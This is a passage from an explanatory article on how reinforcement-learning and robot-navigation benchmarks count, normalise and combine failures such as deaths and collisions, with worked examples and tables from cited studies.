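Standard software packages still differ on whether losing a life ends a training episode by default. Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training environments, leaves this option off, and its documentation cites the 2017 recommendation. EnvPool, which runs many games in parallel, also leaves it off, but Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* turns it on. Two researchers who run the same algorithm with default settings may therefore train their agents under different rules.

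The setting also changes the number of deaths per episode if it stays on during evaluation. Suppose an agent plays 100 games and loses all three lives in each, for a total of 300 deaths. If episodes end at game over, there are 100 episodes and three deaths per episode. If they end at each lost life, there are 300 episodes and one death per episode, which is the maximum possible. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation warns that the option can cause confusion in testing for another reason. After a lost life, the command that normally restarts the game only makes the agent do nothing for one step, and the old game continues.

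### How the definition of a collision changes the result

Pham, Luong and Le (2026) measured how much it matters which events count as failures, though in navigation rather than games. In *Successful but Unsafe*, they tested six published agents that navigate simulated buildings by following written instructions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". An episode succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal. The simulator reports a collision when an obstacle or the edge of the walkable area shortens a forward step.

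When an agent hits an obstacle, the simulator can apply one of two rules. Sliding, which is common in such tests, lets the agent glide along the obstacle and keep moving. Blocking leaves it more or less where it was. Pham and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,839 episodes under both rules. All figures in the table are percentages, and "contact" means at least one collision during the episode.

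| Agent | Success rate, sliding | Success rate, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 |
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 |

With sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes contain contact. OmniNav has the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact, but with blocking it drops to third by success rate. Only three of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed state which rule they used.

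StreamVLN collides far more under blocking than under sliding, with the average share of its steps that end in a collision rising from 6.8% to 41.4%. Yet the share of its successes with contact falls from 38.5% to 17.6%, which makes blocking seem safer. This share falls because an agent that hits something under blocking often gets stuck and fails, which removes the episode from the calculation. Across the six agents, 44% to 91% of the successes with contact under sliding turn into failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact.

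Which agent looks worse also depends on whether the evaluator counts collision steps or collision events. A collision step is any step that an obstacle shortens, and a collision event is an unbroken run of such steps. With blocking, CMA averages more collision steps per episode than StreamVLN (299.8 versus 201.5) but far fewer collision events (3.63 versus 46.78), because it keeps pushing against the same obstacle.

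An intervention can reduce collision steps while increasing collision events. Pham and colleagues added a program that stops an agent from walking into obstacles it can detect and turns it towards a clear path. For OmniNav with blocking, the program reduced collision steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode but raised events from 3.36 to 6.27. Events rose partly because the program breaks one long push into several short contacts. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers.

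Some navigation software infers a collision from a lack of movement instead of using the simulator's collision report. Pham and colleagues tested a version that counts a forward step as a collision if the agent moves less than a tenth of a millimetre. An agent that slides along an obstacle usually moves further than that, so the method misses most contact. It detects contact in only 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes, compared with 41.7% using the simulator's report.

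If a game character touches a wall of spikes for two seconds at 60 frames per second, an evaluator could record 120 failures by counting each frame, or one by counting the whole contact.

### Severity

None of these counts distinguishes a light touch from a hard impact. Pham and colleagues note that their collision signal records contact but contains no information about force, speed or damage. A life counter has a similar limit in games with a health bar, because it does not record damage short of death.

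The rewards *Beyond The Rainbow* used for its Wii games show one way to grade failures. In a Mortal Kombat game, the agent loses 1 point for each tenth of its health bar and another 10 when its health reaches zero. It therefore loses 1 point for a blow that takes a tenth of the bar if it survives, and 11 if it does not. In Mario Kart, the agent loses 0.01 points for every frame below 65 km/h. If it stays that slow for more than 80 frames, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. The penalty for forty slow frames is only 0.4 points, so a long crash lowers the score much more than a brief one.

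These numbers were chosen to help agents learn, and an evaluator who used them to measure how bad failures are would need to justify that separately. On the Mortal Kombat scale, eleven small injuries in fights the agent survives are as bad as one fatal blow of the same size. Adding up gains and losses can also hide failures. In Super Mario Galaxy, the agent gets 1 point for gaining a life and loses 1 for losing a life, so an agent that gains five lives and loses five has the same total as one that gains and loses none.

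### Suicide and unavoidable deaths

The life counter drops by one whether an enemy corners the agent or the agent jumps off a platform. To tell these deaths apart, an evaluator needs to record the cause of each one, as in the Crafter study, and compare deaths with reward, as in Road Runner.

Another question is whether the agent could have survived. The definition of a safe policy in Giacobbe and Kroening's study takes this into account. A path is a possible continuation of the game, and it is safe if it contains no unsafe state. A policy π is safe if, in every state s, one of two conditions holds:

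- some safe path from s begins with the action π(s), or
- no path from s is safe.

Under the second condition, an action does not count as a failure if the agent could no longer avoid failing. The policy as a whole still fails if an earlier action led the agent into that situation when a safe alternative existed.

Checking every path to the end of the game is impractical, because 18 joystick actions allow up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, paths of just five steps. Giacobbe and colleagues also define a bounded version that checks only a fixed number of steps ahead. With a limit of five steps, this version never counts missing the pins in Bowling as a failure. When the agent throws, the miss is more than five steps away, and by the time it is within five steps, no action can prevent it.

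The definition can also be too lenient in games with random events. It requires only that some safe path remain possible after the chosen action, however unlikely that path is, so an action that kills the agent 99 times in 100 would meet the requirement. In other cases the definition is too strict. Suppose an enemy appears without warning and kills the agent, which could have survived only by jumping a second earlier. Under the definition, this death is the policy's fault because a safe path existed, even though nothing on the screen gave the agent a reason to jump.

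## Turning failure counts into comparable rates

A death count means little unless we know how much the agent played. Agent A in the platform game died 120 times in 40,000 steps, and an agent that died 120 times in a million steps would be far safer. Evaluators therefore divide deaths by exposure, the amount of play during which deaths could have happened. The resulting rate is enough to compare agents within one game, but comparisons across games must also account for some games being much deadlier than others.

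### Choosing what to divide by

An evaluator can divide deaths by episodes, by steps or by successes. Dividing steps by deaths gives the mean survival time, the average number of steps per death. The table shows all four measures for the three agents from the platform game, each of which played 100 episodes.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per episode | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
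| Deaths per 1,000 steps | 3.0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Deaths per success | 1.33 | 0.125 | undefined |
| Mean survival time (steps) | 333 | 8,000 | no deaths |

A dies 12 times as often as B per episode, 24 times as often per step and about 11 times as often per success. The per-step ratio is twice the per-episode ratio because A's episodes last 400 steps on average and B's last 800.

The best denominator depends on where the danger comes from. If enemies appear at a steady pace, every extra step adds risk, so deaths per step is the natural rate. If the danger comes from pits that every agent has to cross once, time hardly matters. For example, if two agents each fall into a pit once in ten levels, but one needs 200 steps per level and the other 800, the fast agent has 0.5 deaths per 1,000 steps and the slow one 0.125. The fast agent's rate is four times as high, although both die equally often per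 level.

Deaths per success is the inverse of the kill-to-death ratio used in shooting games, with successes in place of kills. It is undefined for agent C, which has no deaths and no successes. It can also give a good score to an agent that hardly plays. An agent that reaches the flag once without dying and stands still in the other 99 episodes scores 0, the best possible value.

A rate per step should also specify whether a step is a frame or a decision. Bellemare and colleagues' agents chose an action every five frames, and many later agents choose one every four. One death per 1,000 decisions is therefore 0.2 deaths per 1,000 frames at the five-frame interval and 0.25 at the four-frame interval.

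The rate also depends on whether episodes are pooled before dividing or given separate rates that are then averaged. If an agent dies after 10 steps in one episode and survives all 990 steps of another, pooling them gives one death per 1,000 steps. Averaging the two episodes' rates gives 50 deaths per 1,000 steps, because the first episode's rate is 100 and the second's is 0. The pooled figure is usually the better estimate because it weights every step equally.

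### Hazard and the chance of survival

The hazard h is the probability that an agent dies at a given step if it has survived until then. If h is the same at every step, the chance of surviving T steps is

(1 − h)^T

A's hazard is 0.003 and its average episode has 400 steps, so its chance of surviving an episode of that length is 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 30%. B's hazard is 0.000125 and its average episode has 800 steps, so its chance is about 90%. These figures match the records, in which 30 of A's episodes and 90 of B's contain no death. Over 800 steps, A's chance of surviving would fall to 9%.

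An agent needs a very small hazard to be likely to survive a long game. A five-minute Atari game has 18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions for an agent that acts every four frames. To have a 99% chance of surviving it, the agent must die no more than about once per 450,000 decisions.

Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification. For an agent with A's average of 1.2 deaths per episode, it predicts about 36 episodes in 100 with one death, 22 with two and 12 with three, while A's actual counts were 30, 30 and 10. In a real platform game, most steps carry no risk and a few jumps carry nearly all of it. The risk can also change during an episode. In the Crafter study, for example, nearly all the lava deaths came when the agent's food, water or energy was almost gone. An average rate from the first level may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in the second, and an evaluator with enough recorded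 deaths can calculate a separate rate for each level or stretch of play.

### Full games, time limits and idle agents

Many games end only when the player has lost every life. If the player starts with three lives and cannot earn more, every completed game contains exactly three deaths, however well the agent plays. An agent that lasts one minute and an agent that lasts four have the same number of deaths per game, but the first has 0.83 deaths per 1,000 frames and the second has 0.21.

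A time limit makes deaths per game vary again, but only among agents good enough to reach it. It also distorts survival times, because the evaluator doesn't know how much longer an agent that reached the limit would have lasted. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, suppose two agents have a single life each and a limit of 1,000 steps, and one dies on average once in 8,000 steps and the other once in 16,000. Their episodes average about 940 and 969 steps, a difference of only 3%, even though the first agent dies twice as often per step. Leaving out the episodes that reached the limit shrinks the difference further, because the remaining episodes average about 490 and 495 steps.

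The remedy is to keep the censored episodes and divide the total number of steps played by the total number of deaths. For the first agent, that is 940 steps per episode divided by about 0.1175 deaths per episode, which gives the true value of 8,000 steps per death. This works if the hazard is roughly constant. If most of the danger lies beyond step 1,000, no calculation on these episodes can detect it.

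Toromanoff and colleagues argue for removing the time limit, or in practice setting it at 100 hours. For their retrained Rainbow agent, the median score rose only from 2.35% of the human world record with a five-minute limit to 2.83% with no limit, but the mean rose from 14.86% to 24.54%. This is probably because the agent lost all its lives within five minutes in most games but could play on almost indefinitely in a few.

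Unlimited play can also distort death rates, because a game may freeze without ending. In Battle Zone, a bug in the emulator (the program that imitates the console) regularly freezes the game, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended it. A 20-hour frozen game would add 4.3 million frames without a death to the denominator. To end such games, Toromanoff and colleagues stop play after five minutes without any reward. An evaluator who measures death rates would also have to exclude the frozen stretch from the exposure.

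Idle agents cause a similar distortion without any bug. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing was the best policy they tested in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because an agent that doesn't play never loses points. Toromanoff and colleagues report that learning agents also end up doing nothing in Tennis and Pitfall, where random exploration brings far more losses than gains. Where standing still is safe, an idle agent gets the same perfect record as agent C, whatever the unit of exposure, and playing for longer strengthens that record.

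### Random play and human play as reference points

Two deaths per 1,000 steps may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Evaluators can account for this by comparing the agent's death rate with that of random play, a human player, or both. The two comparisons can give very different results, as two invented games illustrate. All figures are deaths per 1,000 steps.

| | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|
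| Random play | 10 | 12 |
| Human | 0.5 | 5 |
| Agent | 2 | 6 |

The first option is to adapt the human-normalised score, so that random play gets 0 and the human gets 1:

(random − agent) / (random − human)

The agent gets 8/9.5 = 0.84 in X and 6/7 = 0.86 in Y, so it seems to play about equally safely in both. The second option is to divide the agent's rate by the human's. The agent then dies 4.0 times as often as the human in X but only 1.2 times as often in Y. Dividing by the random-play rate reverses the order, because the agent dies 0.2 times as often as random play in X and 0.5 times as often in Y.

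The first formula measures the share of the deaths separating random play from human play that the agent has avoided. In X, an agent can get a high value just by avoiding careless deaths, so the value changes little as good agents improve. If the agent halved its death rate from 2 to 1, its value would rise only from 0.84 to 0.95, while its multiple of the human rate would fall from 4 to 2. The multiple is more informative for agents that already play well, but it doesn't show how many more deaths the agent has than the human, which is 1.5 per 1,000 steps in X and 1.0 in Y.

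The result also depends on whether the evaluator rescales death rates or survival times, even though each is the inverse of the other. In X, random play survives 100 steps per death, the agent 500 and the human 2,000. In Y, they survive about 83, 167 and 200. Rescaled in the same way, the agent's survival time scores 0.21 in X and 0.71 in Y, while its death rate scores 0.84 and 0.86. An agent that avoids 80% of the deaths of random play can therefore look nearly as good as a human when scored by death rate but not much better than random play when scored by survival time.

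### The survival score of IPR-1

A recent measure of this kind uses survival time. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) present a game-playing system that combines a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, with a second network that predicts the results of its actions. They collected over 1,000 games, most of them for old consoles, and scored agents separately on survival, exploration and reaching the game's goals. In the survival test, an agent should ignore the original goal and stay alive as long as possible. Its lifetime is the average number of steps before an irreversible failure, such as losing all lives or running out of health.

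Random play dies within tens of steps in some of these games and lasts for thousands in others, so raw lifetimes are not comparable. The main text divides the agent's mean lifetime by a reference length for each game, for example the median lifetime of random play. The supplement gives a different rule, with L for a mean lifetime:

H = 10^(⌊log₁₀ L(random)⌋ + 1)

survival score = L(agent) / H

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down to a whole number", so H is the next power of ten above the lifetime of random play. H is 100 if random play lasts 20 or 80 steps, and 1,000 if it lasts 200 or 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues chose this unit to keep the scores in a similar range without dividing by the exact random result.

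Under this rule, a small difference in how long random play lasts can change H tenfold. H is 100 if random play lasts 99 steps, but 1,000 if it lasts 101. An agent that survives 300 steps scores 3.0 in the first game and 0.30 in the second, although it lasts about three times as long as random play in both. Random play can score anything from 0.1 to just under 1, so a score of 0.5 may be better or worse than random.

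For the main results, on 200 games, Zhang and colleagues rescale each game's scores relative to random and human play. If they used the usual formula, H doesn't affect the results, because it divides every term and cancels out. Their system averages 0.252 for survival, compared with 0.140 for the language model GPT-5 instructed to survive and 0.125 for PPO trained to survive. These values are low partly because they are based on survival times, as in game X.

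The system does better in the rankings than its mean score suggests. Among 30 competitors, including random play and the humans, its average survival rank is 2.6, while the humans' is 5.7. The system is in the top three in 72.0% of the games and the humans in 46.3%, so it must have outlived them in at least 25.7% of the games. It should score more than 1 point in each of those games, so its mean would be about 0.26 even if it scored 0 in all the others, but the reported mean is slightly lower.

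One possible explanation is that the scale is reversed in some games, because a person who goes looking for enemies may die sooner than random play does. If random play lasts 500 steps, the person 400 and the agent 600, the agent scores (600 − 500)/(400 − 500) = −1, even though it survived longest. An evaluator who uses this formula should check that the human outlives random play in every game.

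### Safety Gym's comparison with PPO

Another possible reference is a standard learning algorithm. In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, in which three simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching the wrong things. They divided each result by that of ordinary PPO, trained without any information about costs:

normalised return = R / R(PPO)

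normalised constraint violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

R and C are the average return and cost per episode at the end of training, and ρ is the average cost per step over all of training. The limit d was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps. If PPO has a cost of 100 and a second agent has a cost of 40, the second agent's normalised violation is (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.2. Any agent with a cost of 25 or less gets 0, so an agent that just meets the limit scores the same as one that never does anything unsafe.

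The small number ε, set at 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero when PPO itself meets the limit, but the result can still be far too large. On a task where PPO has a cost of 25, an agent with a cost of 26 would have a normalised violation of a million, and an average over this and 17 other tasks would reflect this task alone. The formula therefore suits only tasks where an agent trained without regard to safety clearly exceeds the limit.

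The cost rate has no such threshold. Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial", since they could have counted only the costs above the limit. They argue that every unsafe step should count because equal sums of costs usually mean equal risk. If the average training episode stays within the limit d, the cost rate is at most d divided by the episode length, here 25/1,000 = 0.025.

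Normalising hides that link. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty for costs during training, had a normalised cost rate of 0.245, averaged over the 18 tasks. That would mean a rate of 0.015, well within the limit, on a task where PPO's own rate is 0.06, but 0.061, more than twice the limit, on a task where PPO's rate is 0.25. By the end of training, its normalised violation was only 0.026, so most of its unsafe steps in excess of the limit had disappeared, but over the whole run it had still taken about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO.

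A reference agent is cheaper than a human and isn't affected by fatigue, but its scores can change with its implementation and training. The values for PPO came from one implementation after a fixed amount of training. A better-tuned PPO that earned more reward by taking more risks would lower every other algorithm's normalised cost without making any of them safer.

Later work kept only parts of this scheme. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023), which trains robots from camera images, still reports costs over training relative to PPO's. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a successor to Safety Gym, still divides return by PPO's, but its main comparison measures cost relative to the permitted limit, so a value of 1.00 is exactly at the limit.

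### Dividing by a permitted limit

With a limit of 0.1 deaths per episode in the platform game, agent A's normalised cost is 1.20/0.1 = 12, agent B's is 1.0 and agent C's is 0. The calculation doesn't require a random player, human or reference agent. Any value above 1 means the agent died more often than the designer allowed.

This form is now common in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour and does not practise for itself. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as

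normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε)

where C is the agent's total cost per episode, κ is the limit and ε is a small positive number that keeps the fraction defined when the limit is zero. The paper rescales reward separately, between the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task.

A normalised cost of 1 represents whatever limit the researchers chose, and that limit varies between papers. For tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses limits of 20, 40 and 80, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10. An agent with an average cost of 15 would have a normalised cost of 1.5 under the limit of 10 and count as unsafe. It would count as safe under the limits of 20 and 80, with normalised costs of 0.75 and about 0.19. Readers can convert between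 limits if the papers state them, but otherwise they can't compare normalised costs from different papers.

According to the 2026 paper, an agent with a value of at most 1 may still have been unsafe in some states, because the limit applies only to the average cost.

### Zero denominators and averages over games

Random play was the problematic reference for scores, as in Freeway, but for death rates the problem is human play. Random play nearly always dies often enough to divide by, but a skilled human may not die at all, and the ratio then makes any agent that dies even once infinitely worse. Rescaling between random and human play still works in that case. If random play dies 10 times per 1,000 steps, the human never and the agent twice, the agent gets 0.8. Rescaling gives misleading results in games where skill hardly reduces deaths. If random play dies 5.1 times per 1,000 steps, the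 human 5.0 and the agent 6, the agent gets −9 for dying only about a fifth more often than either of them.

Adding a small constant avoids the division by zero but makes the result depend heavily on the constant. Under the offline formula with a limit of zero, an agent with a cost of 1 gets 11 if ε is 0.1 and 101 if ε is 0.01. Leaving out games with a zero reference is no better, because people can play those games without dying, so an agent's deaths there are the easiest to avoid. Plain counts are usually best for these games, such as "the agent died 14 times in 50,000 steps and the human never in 20,000". The amount of human play belongs in the report because a human who did not die in a short test may still have a death rate above zero.

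Normalised values can be averaged across games to give a single number, but one extreme result can distort the mean. When Bellemare and colleagues compared five learning agents, one seemed far better than the rest on average, entirely because of Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the simple reference policies scored about 2. They note that the median is less sensitive to such outliers, and Toromanoff and colleagues consider it more relevant than the mean.

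That advice needs more caution for deaths. If an agent's death rates in five games are 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 4 and 60 times the human rate, the mean is 13.4 and the median is 1.2. The median describes the typical game well, but it would be the same if the last figure were 6 or 6,000. An outlier in death rates may be the most important finding, while outlying scores are often an accident of how a game awards points.

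Averaging ratios across games can also make each of two agents appear to die more often than the other. If agent P dies four times as often as agent Q in one game and a quarter as often in another, P's mean ratio to Q is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, and Q's mean ratio to P is also 2.125. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, gives 1 in both directions. It fails if one agent has a game without deaths, because a single zero makes the product zero.

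A third approach is to count the games in which an agent stays under a limit. Tomilin and colleagues report the percentage of environments in which an algorithm keeps its average cost below 25. Ordinary PPO does so in 25% of environments at the first of three difficulty levels, 12% at the second and 0% at the third. No single environment can dominate this percentage, but a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 260. For scores, Bellemare and colleagues used a curve that shows the share of games in which an agent reaches each possible value. The same curve for death rates would show both how the agent does in a typical game and how bad its worst games are.

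Even a mean without outliers can hide very different results. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return averaged 0.24 over the 18 Safety Gym tasks. Ray and colleagues also report the figure for each robot, which was 0.348 for a simple robot that slides and turns, 0.373 for a wheeled one and 0.0 for a four-legged one. The four-legged robot's normalised violation was 0.021, so it kept close to the cost limit but earned essentially no reward.

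## Combining success and safety in one number

The success rate and the death rate can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In the platform game, agent A has 90 successes and 120 deaths, agent B has 80 successes and 10 deaths, and agent C, which stands still, has no successes and no deaths. Researchers who want a single ranking have to combine the two kinds of result, and most of their formulas do so in one of five ways. They count only the successes in which nothing went wrong, reduce the credit for each success according to what went wrong in it, subtract failures from successes, multiply progress by a penalty, or divide achievement by deaths.

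### Counting only clean successes

A clean success is an episode in which the agent reaches the goal without a single failure event. The safe success rate is the share of all episodes that are clean successes:

safe success rate = clean successes / all episodes

A has 30 clean successes in 100 episodes, B has 70, and C has none, so their rates are 0.30, 0.70, and 0. The formula has no weights to choose. It also gives the same result whether the evaluator counts collision steps or collision events, because a single failure disqualifies the episode.

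*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in a simulated city where a delivery robot has to follow pavements and crossings to its destination. Each of eight vision-language models steered the robot through 108 episodes, covering 36 routes at three levels of crowding. The simulation kept running while the model decided what to do. An episode counts as a clean success only if it has no collision, no contact with a hazard (a tripping obstacle, oil or water) and no traffic violation.

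| Model | Success rate (%) | Safe success rate (%) | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7 | 3.7 | 19.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Inkling | 94.4 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 1.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.7 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 59.5 |

Overall, the models reached the destination in 94.4% of episodes but did so cleanly in only 0.7% (6 of 864). The measure shows how rare clean success was across the group, but it hardly separates the models from one another. Six of the eight tie at zero, although Grok collided nearly three times as often as Fable. Sol ranks second because it had two clean episodes, ahead of three models that collided less often.

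The safe success rate works better when clean successes are neither very rare nor nearly universal. Xu and colleagues also ran the most crowded level with the city frozen while the models were deciding. Collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per episode, and the safe success rates ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. When they let the models reason for longer on the same level with the city moving, collisions rose by half, to 62.0 per episode, but the safe success rate could drop only from 0.7% to zero, a difference of two episodes in 288.

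Another weakness is that every failure event counts the same. In the version of the city tested, stepping in water did not affect the robot's movement, yet it kept an episode from counting as a safe success, just as hitting a pedestrian did. The models touched about 1.8 hazards per episode on average. If those contacts were spread at random, only about one episode in six would have been free of them, so even a robot that never hit anyone would have had a low safe success rate.

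*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms controlled by similar models, sorts every run into one of three outcomes. A run is a "harm" if the robot does damage or risks it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand, even if it also finishes the task. Other runs are either a "safe success" or "safe incomplete". The main measure is the harm rate, the share of runs labelled as harm. The secondary measure, the safe success rate, shows whether a method has reduced harm only by getting less done.

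If any death counts as harm, the platform game comes out like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Safe success | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Safe incomplete | 0% | 20% | 100% |

By safe success rate alone, A would tie with an agent that had 30 clean successes and ran out of time in the other 70 episodes without dying. The harm rate distinguishes them because it is 70% for A and 0% for the other agent.

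The two benchmarks also have different criteria for success. In 29 of the 92 simulated tasks that Zhu and colleagues designed, the instruction is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water, and a robot that refuses is reasonably given a safe success. A robot that never moved would therefore have a safe success rate of about 32% if all tasks counted equally, compared with 0% in the simulated city.

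Papers often report the success rate and the share of episodes without failures, but not the share of episodes that succeeded without a failure. Multiplying the two figures gives this safe success rate only if dying and succeeding are statistically independent, which they rarely are. For A, the product is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, but the safe success rate is 0.30. For B, 90 episodes contain no death, so the product is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, but the safe success rate is 0.70. The error is larger for an agent that reaches the flag in 50 episodes, dying at least once in each, and stands still without dying in the other 50. Its product is 0.25, but its safe success rate is 0.

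The two figures determine only a range for the safe success rate. If s is the success rate and f is the share of episodes without failures, the safe success rate is at least s + f − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and f. For B, the range is 0.70 to 0.80.

### Discounting each success by its collisions

A less drastic option is to reduce the value of a success a little for each failure in it. Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, propose such a measure for a navigation policy that has to steer robots of many shapes and sizes through houses. They call it Success Weighted by Collision:

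SC = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ / (1 + cᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the number of collisions in episode i. A success counts as 1 with no collisions, ½ with one and ⅓ with two. If we count deaths instead of collisions, A scores (30 + 15 + 10)/100 = 0.55 and B scores (70 + 5)/100 = 0.75. The score always lies between the safe success rate and the ordinary success rate.

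The first collision in a successful episode lowers its score by a half, the second by a sixth and the eleventh by less than a hundredth. Eftekhar and colleagues want the first collision to matter most because a single bad collision can damage a real robot, while the difference between 10 and 11 collisions is marginal. This seems right for a robot that scrapes along a wall, but it is harder to defend if each collision is with a different person. An agent with two successes and one collision in each scores 1.0 in total, while an agent with one clean success and one success with ten collisions scores 1.09, despite having five times as many collisions.

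The formula also leaves out everything that happens in failed episodes, because Sᵢ is 0 there. An agent that loses all three lives in every game scores 0, and so does agent C, which never harms anything.

This omission may explain a result in the same paper. The researchers tested their policy on 2,000 random robot bodies, with and without the body's measurements as an extra input.

| | Without measurements | With measurements |
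|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 67.62 | 69.44 |
| Success Weighted by Collision (%) | 42.53 | 44.69 |
| Collisions per 100 steps | 7.77 | 8.0 |
| Episodes without collisions (%) | 46.90 | 46.54 |

With the measurements as input, the combined score improves by about two points, but both pure safety measures get slightly worse. About half of the improvement comes from more successes. The other half comes from a smaller average discount for collisions in successful episodes, which can happen even when the overall collision rate rises if more of the collisions occur in failed episodes. The differences are small, and Eftekhar and colleagues see no clear benefit from the extra input, but a reader who saw only the combined score would conclude that the policy had become safer.

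The last row of the table also needs careful reading, because it counts every episode without a collision, whether or not the robot arrived. Agent C would get 100% on this measure. These figures only narrow the first policy's safe success rate to between about 17% and 43%.

### Subtracting weighted failures

Safety can also enter as a deduction. The simplest version subtracts a penalty w for every death:

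score = success rate − w × deaths per episode

A gets 0.90 − 1.20w, B gets 0.80 − 0.10w and C gets 0. Which of them wins depends on w:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.795 | 0 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| w = 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| w = 10 | −11.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

The weight w sets how many successes a death is worth. A leads B only if w is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Over 100 episodes, A has 10 more successes than B and 110 more deaths, so ranking A first means accepting 11 extra deaths for each extra success. A falls behind agent C, which does nothing, when w is above 0.75, and B falls behind C when w is above 8.

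Failures can also have different weights according to who or what gets hurt. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2025), in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*, simulate a street robot that has to reach a distant goal among adults, children, cyclists and fixed obstacles. An episode ends at the first collision. Their weighted score is

success rate − adults − 4 × children − 2 × bicycles − 0.5 × obstacles

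where each word stands for the share of episodes that end in a collision of that kind. The researchers compared their new method, HMP-DRL, with two earlier ones over 1,000 test episodes. All figures except the weighted score are percentages of episodes.

| | SARL | EB-CADRL | HMP-DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 52.4 | 64.9 | 83.6 |
| Hit an adult | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hit a bicycle | 15.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
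| Hit a child | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Hit an obstacle | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Ran out of time | 18.7 | 22.3 | 4.1 |
| Weighted score | 0.045 | 0.4525 | 0.685 |

Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky describe the drop in collisions with children, from 15 in 1,000 episodes to 4, as HMP-DRL's largest safety gain and a strong contribution to its score. But the drop accounts for only 0.044 of HMP-DRL's 0.2325 lead over EB-CADRL, and about 80% of the lead comes from a higher success rate. The two methods collide almost equally often overall, in 12.3% and 12.8% of episodes, and the main difference is that HMP-DRL seldom runs out of time. Because the score is weighted for safety, a reader might think HMP-DRL is much safer, when most of its lead comes from reaching the goal more often.

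The weights also seem less protective than the factor of four suggests. A robot that reached its goal in 80% of episodes and hit a child in the other 20% would score 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, the same as a robot that ran out of time in every episode and never touched anyone. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky say that the weights can be tuned to the priorities of each application, which is sensible, but scores computed with different weights can't be compared.

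The weights hardly affect the ranking in this test. HMP-DRL and EB-CADRL both do better than SARL at reaching the goal and at avoiding every kind of collision, so no set of positive weights could put SARL ahead of either. The choice of weights matters more in an easier test with only three moving people or bicycles. SARL reached the goal slightly more often than EB-CADRL in that test (71.9% against 71.2%) but had more collisions of every kind, and EB-CADRL has the better weighted score, 0.671 against 0.6465. SARL would score higher if all four weights were less than about a fifth of their current size, but its lead of seven successes in 1,000 episodes could easily be chance.

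SafeLife, a set of game levels that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley published in 2019, also uses a weighted sum. The levels take place in a grid world full of living patterns, which an agent can damage while pursuing its task. The score adds points for completing the task and for speed, and subtracts points for unnecessary damage. An agent can therefore make up for some damage by finishing sooner.

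A weighted sum can cover failures alone. For one comparison, Xu and colleagues combine the events in their simulated city into a safety score:

safety score = −(collisions + hazard contacts + 10 × traffic violations) / episodes

This score does not include success. The paper states that the factor of 10 is a chosen weight and was not calibrated against physical harm. On this scale, stepping onto a crossing without a green signal is as bad as ten collisions with pedestrians. The simulator already records any collision that follows a traffic violation as a separate event, which weakens the argument that violations deserve a high weight because they can lead to serious accidents.

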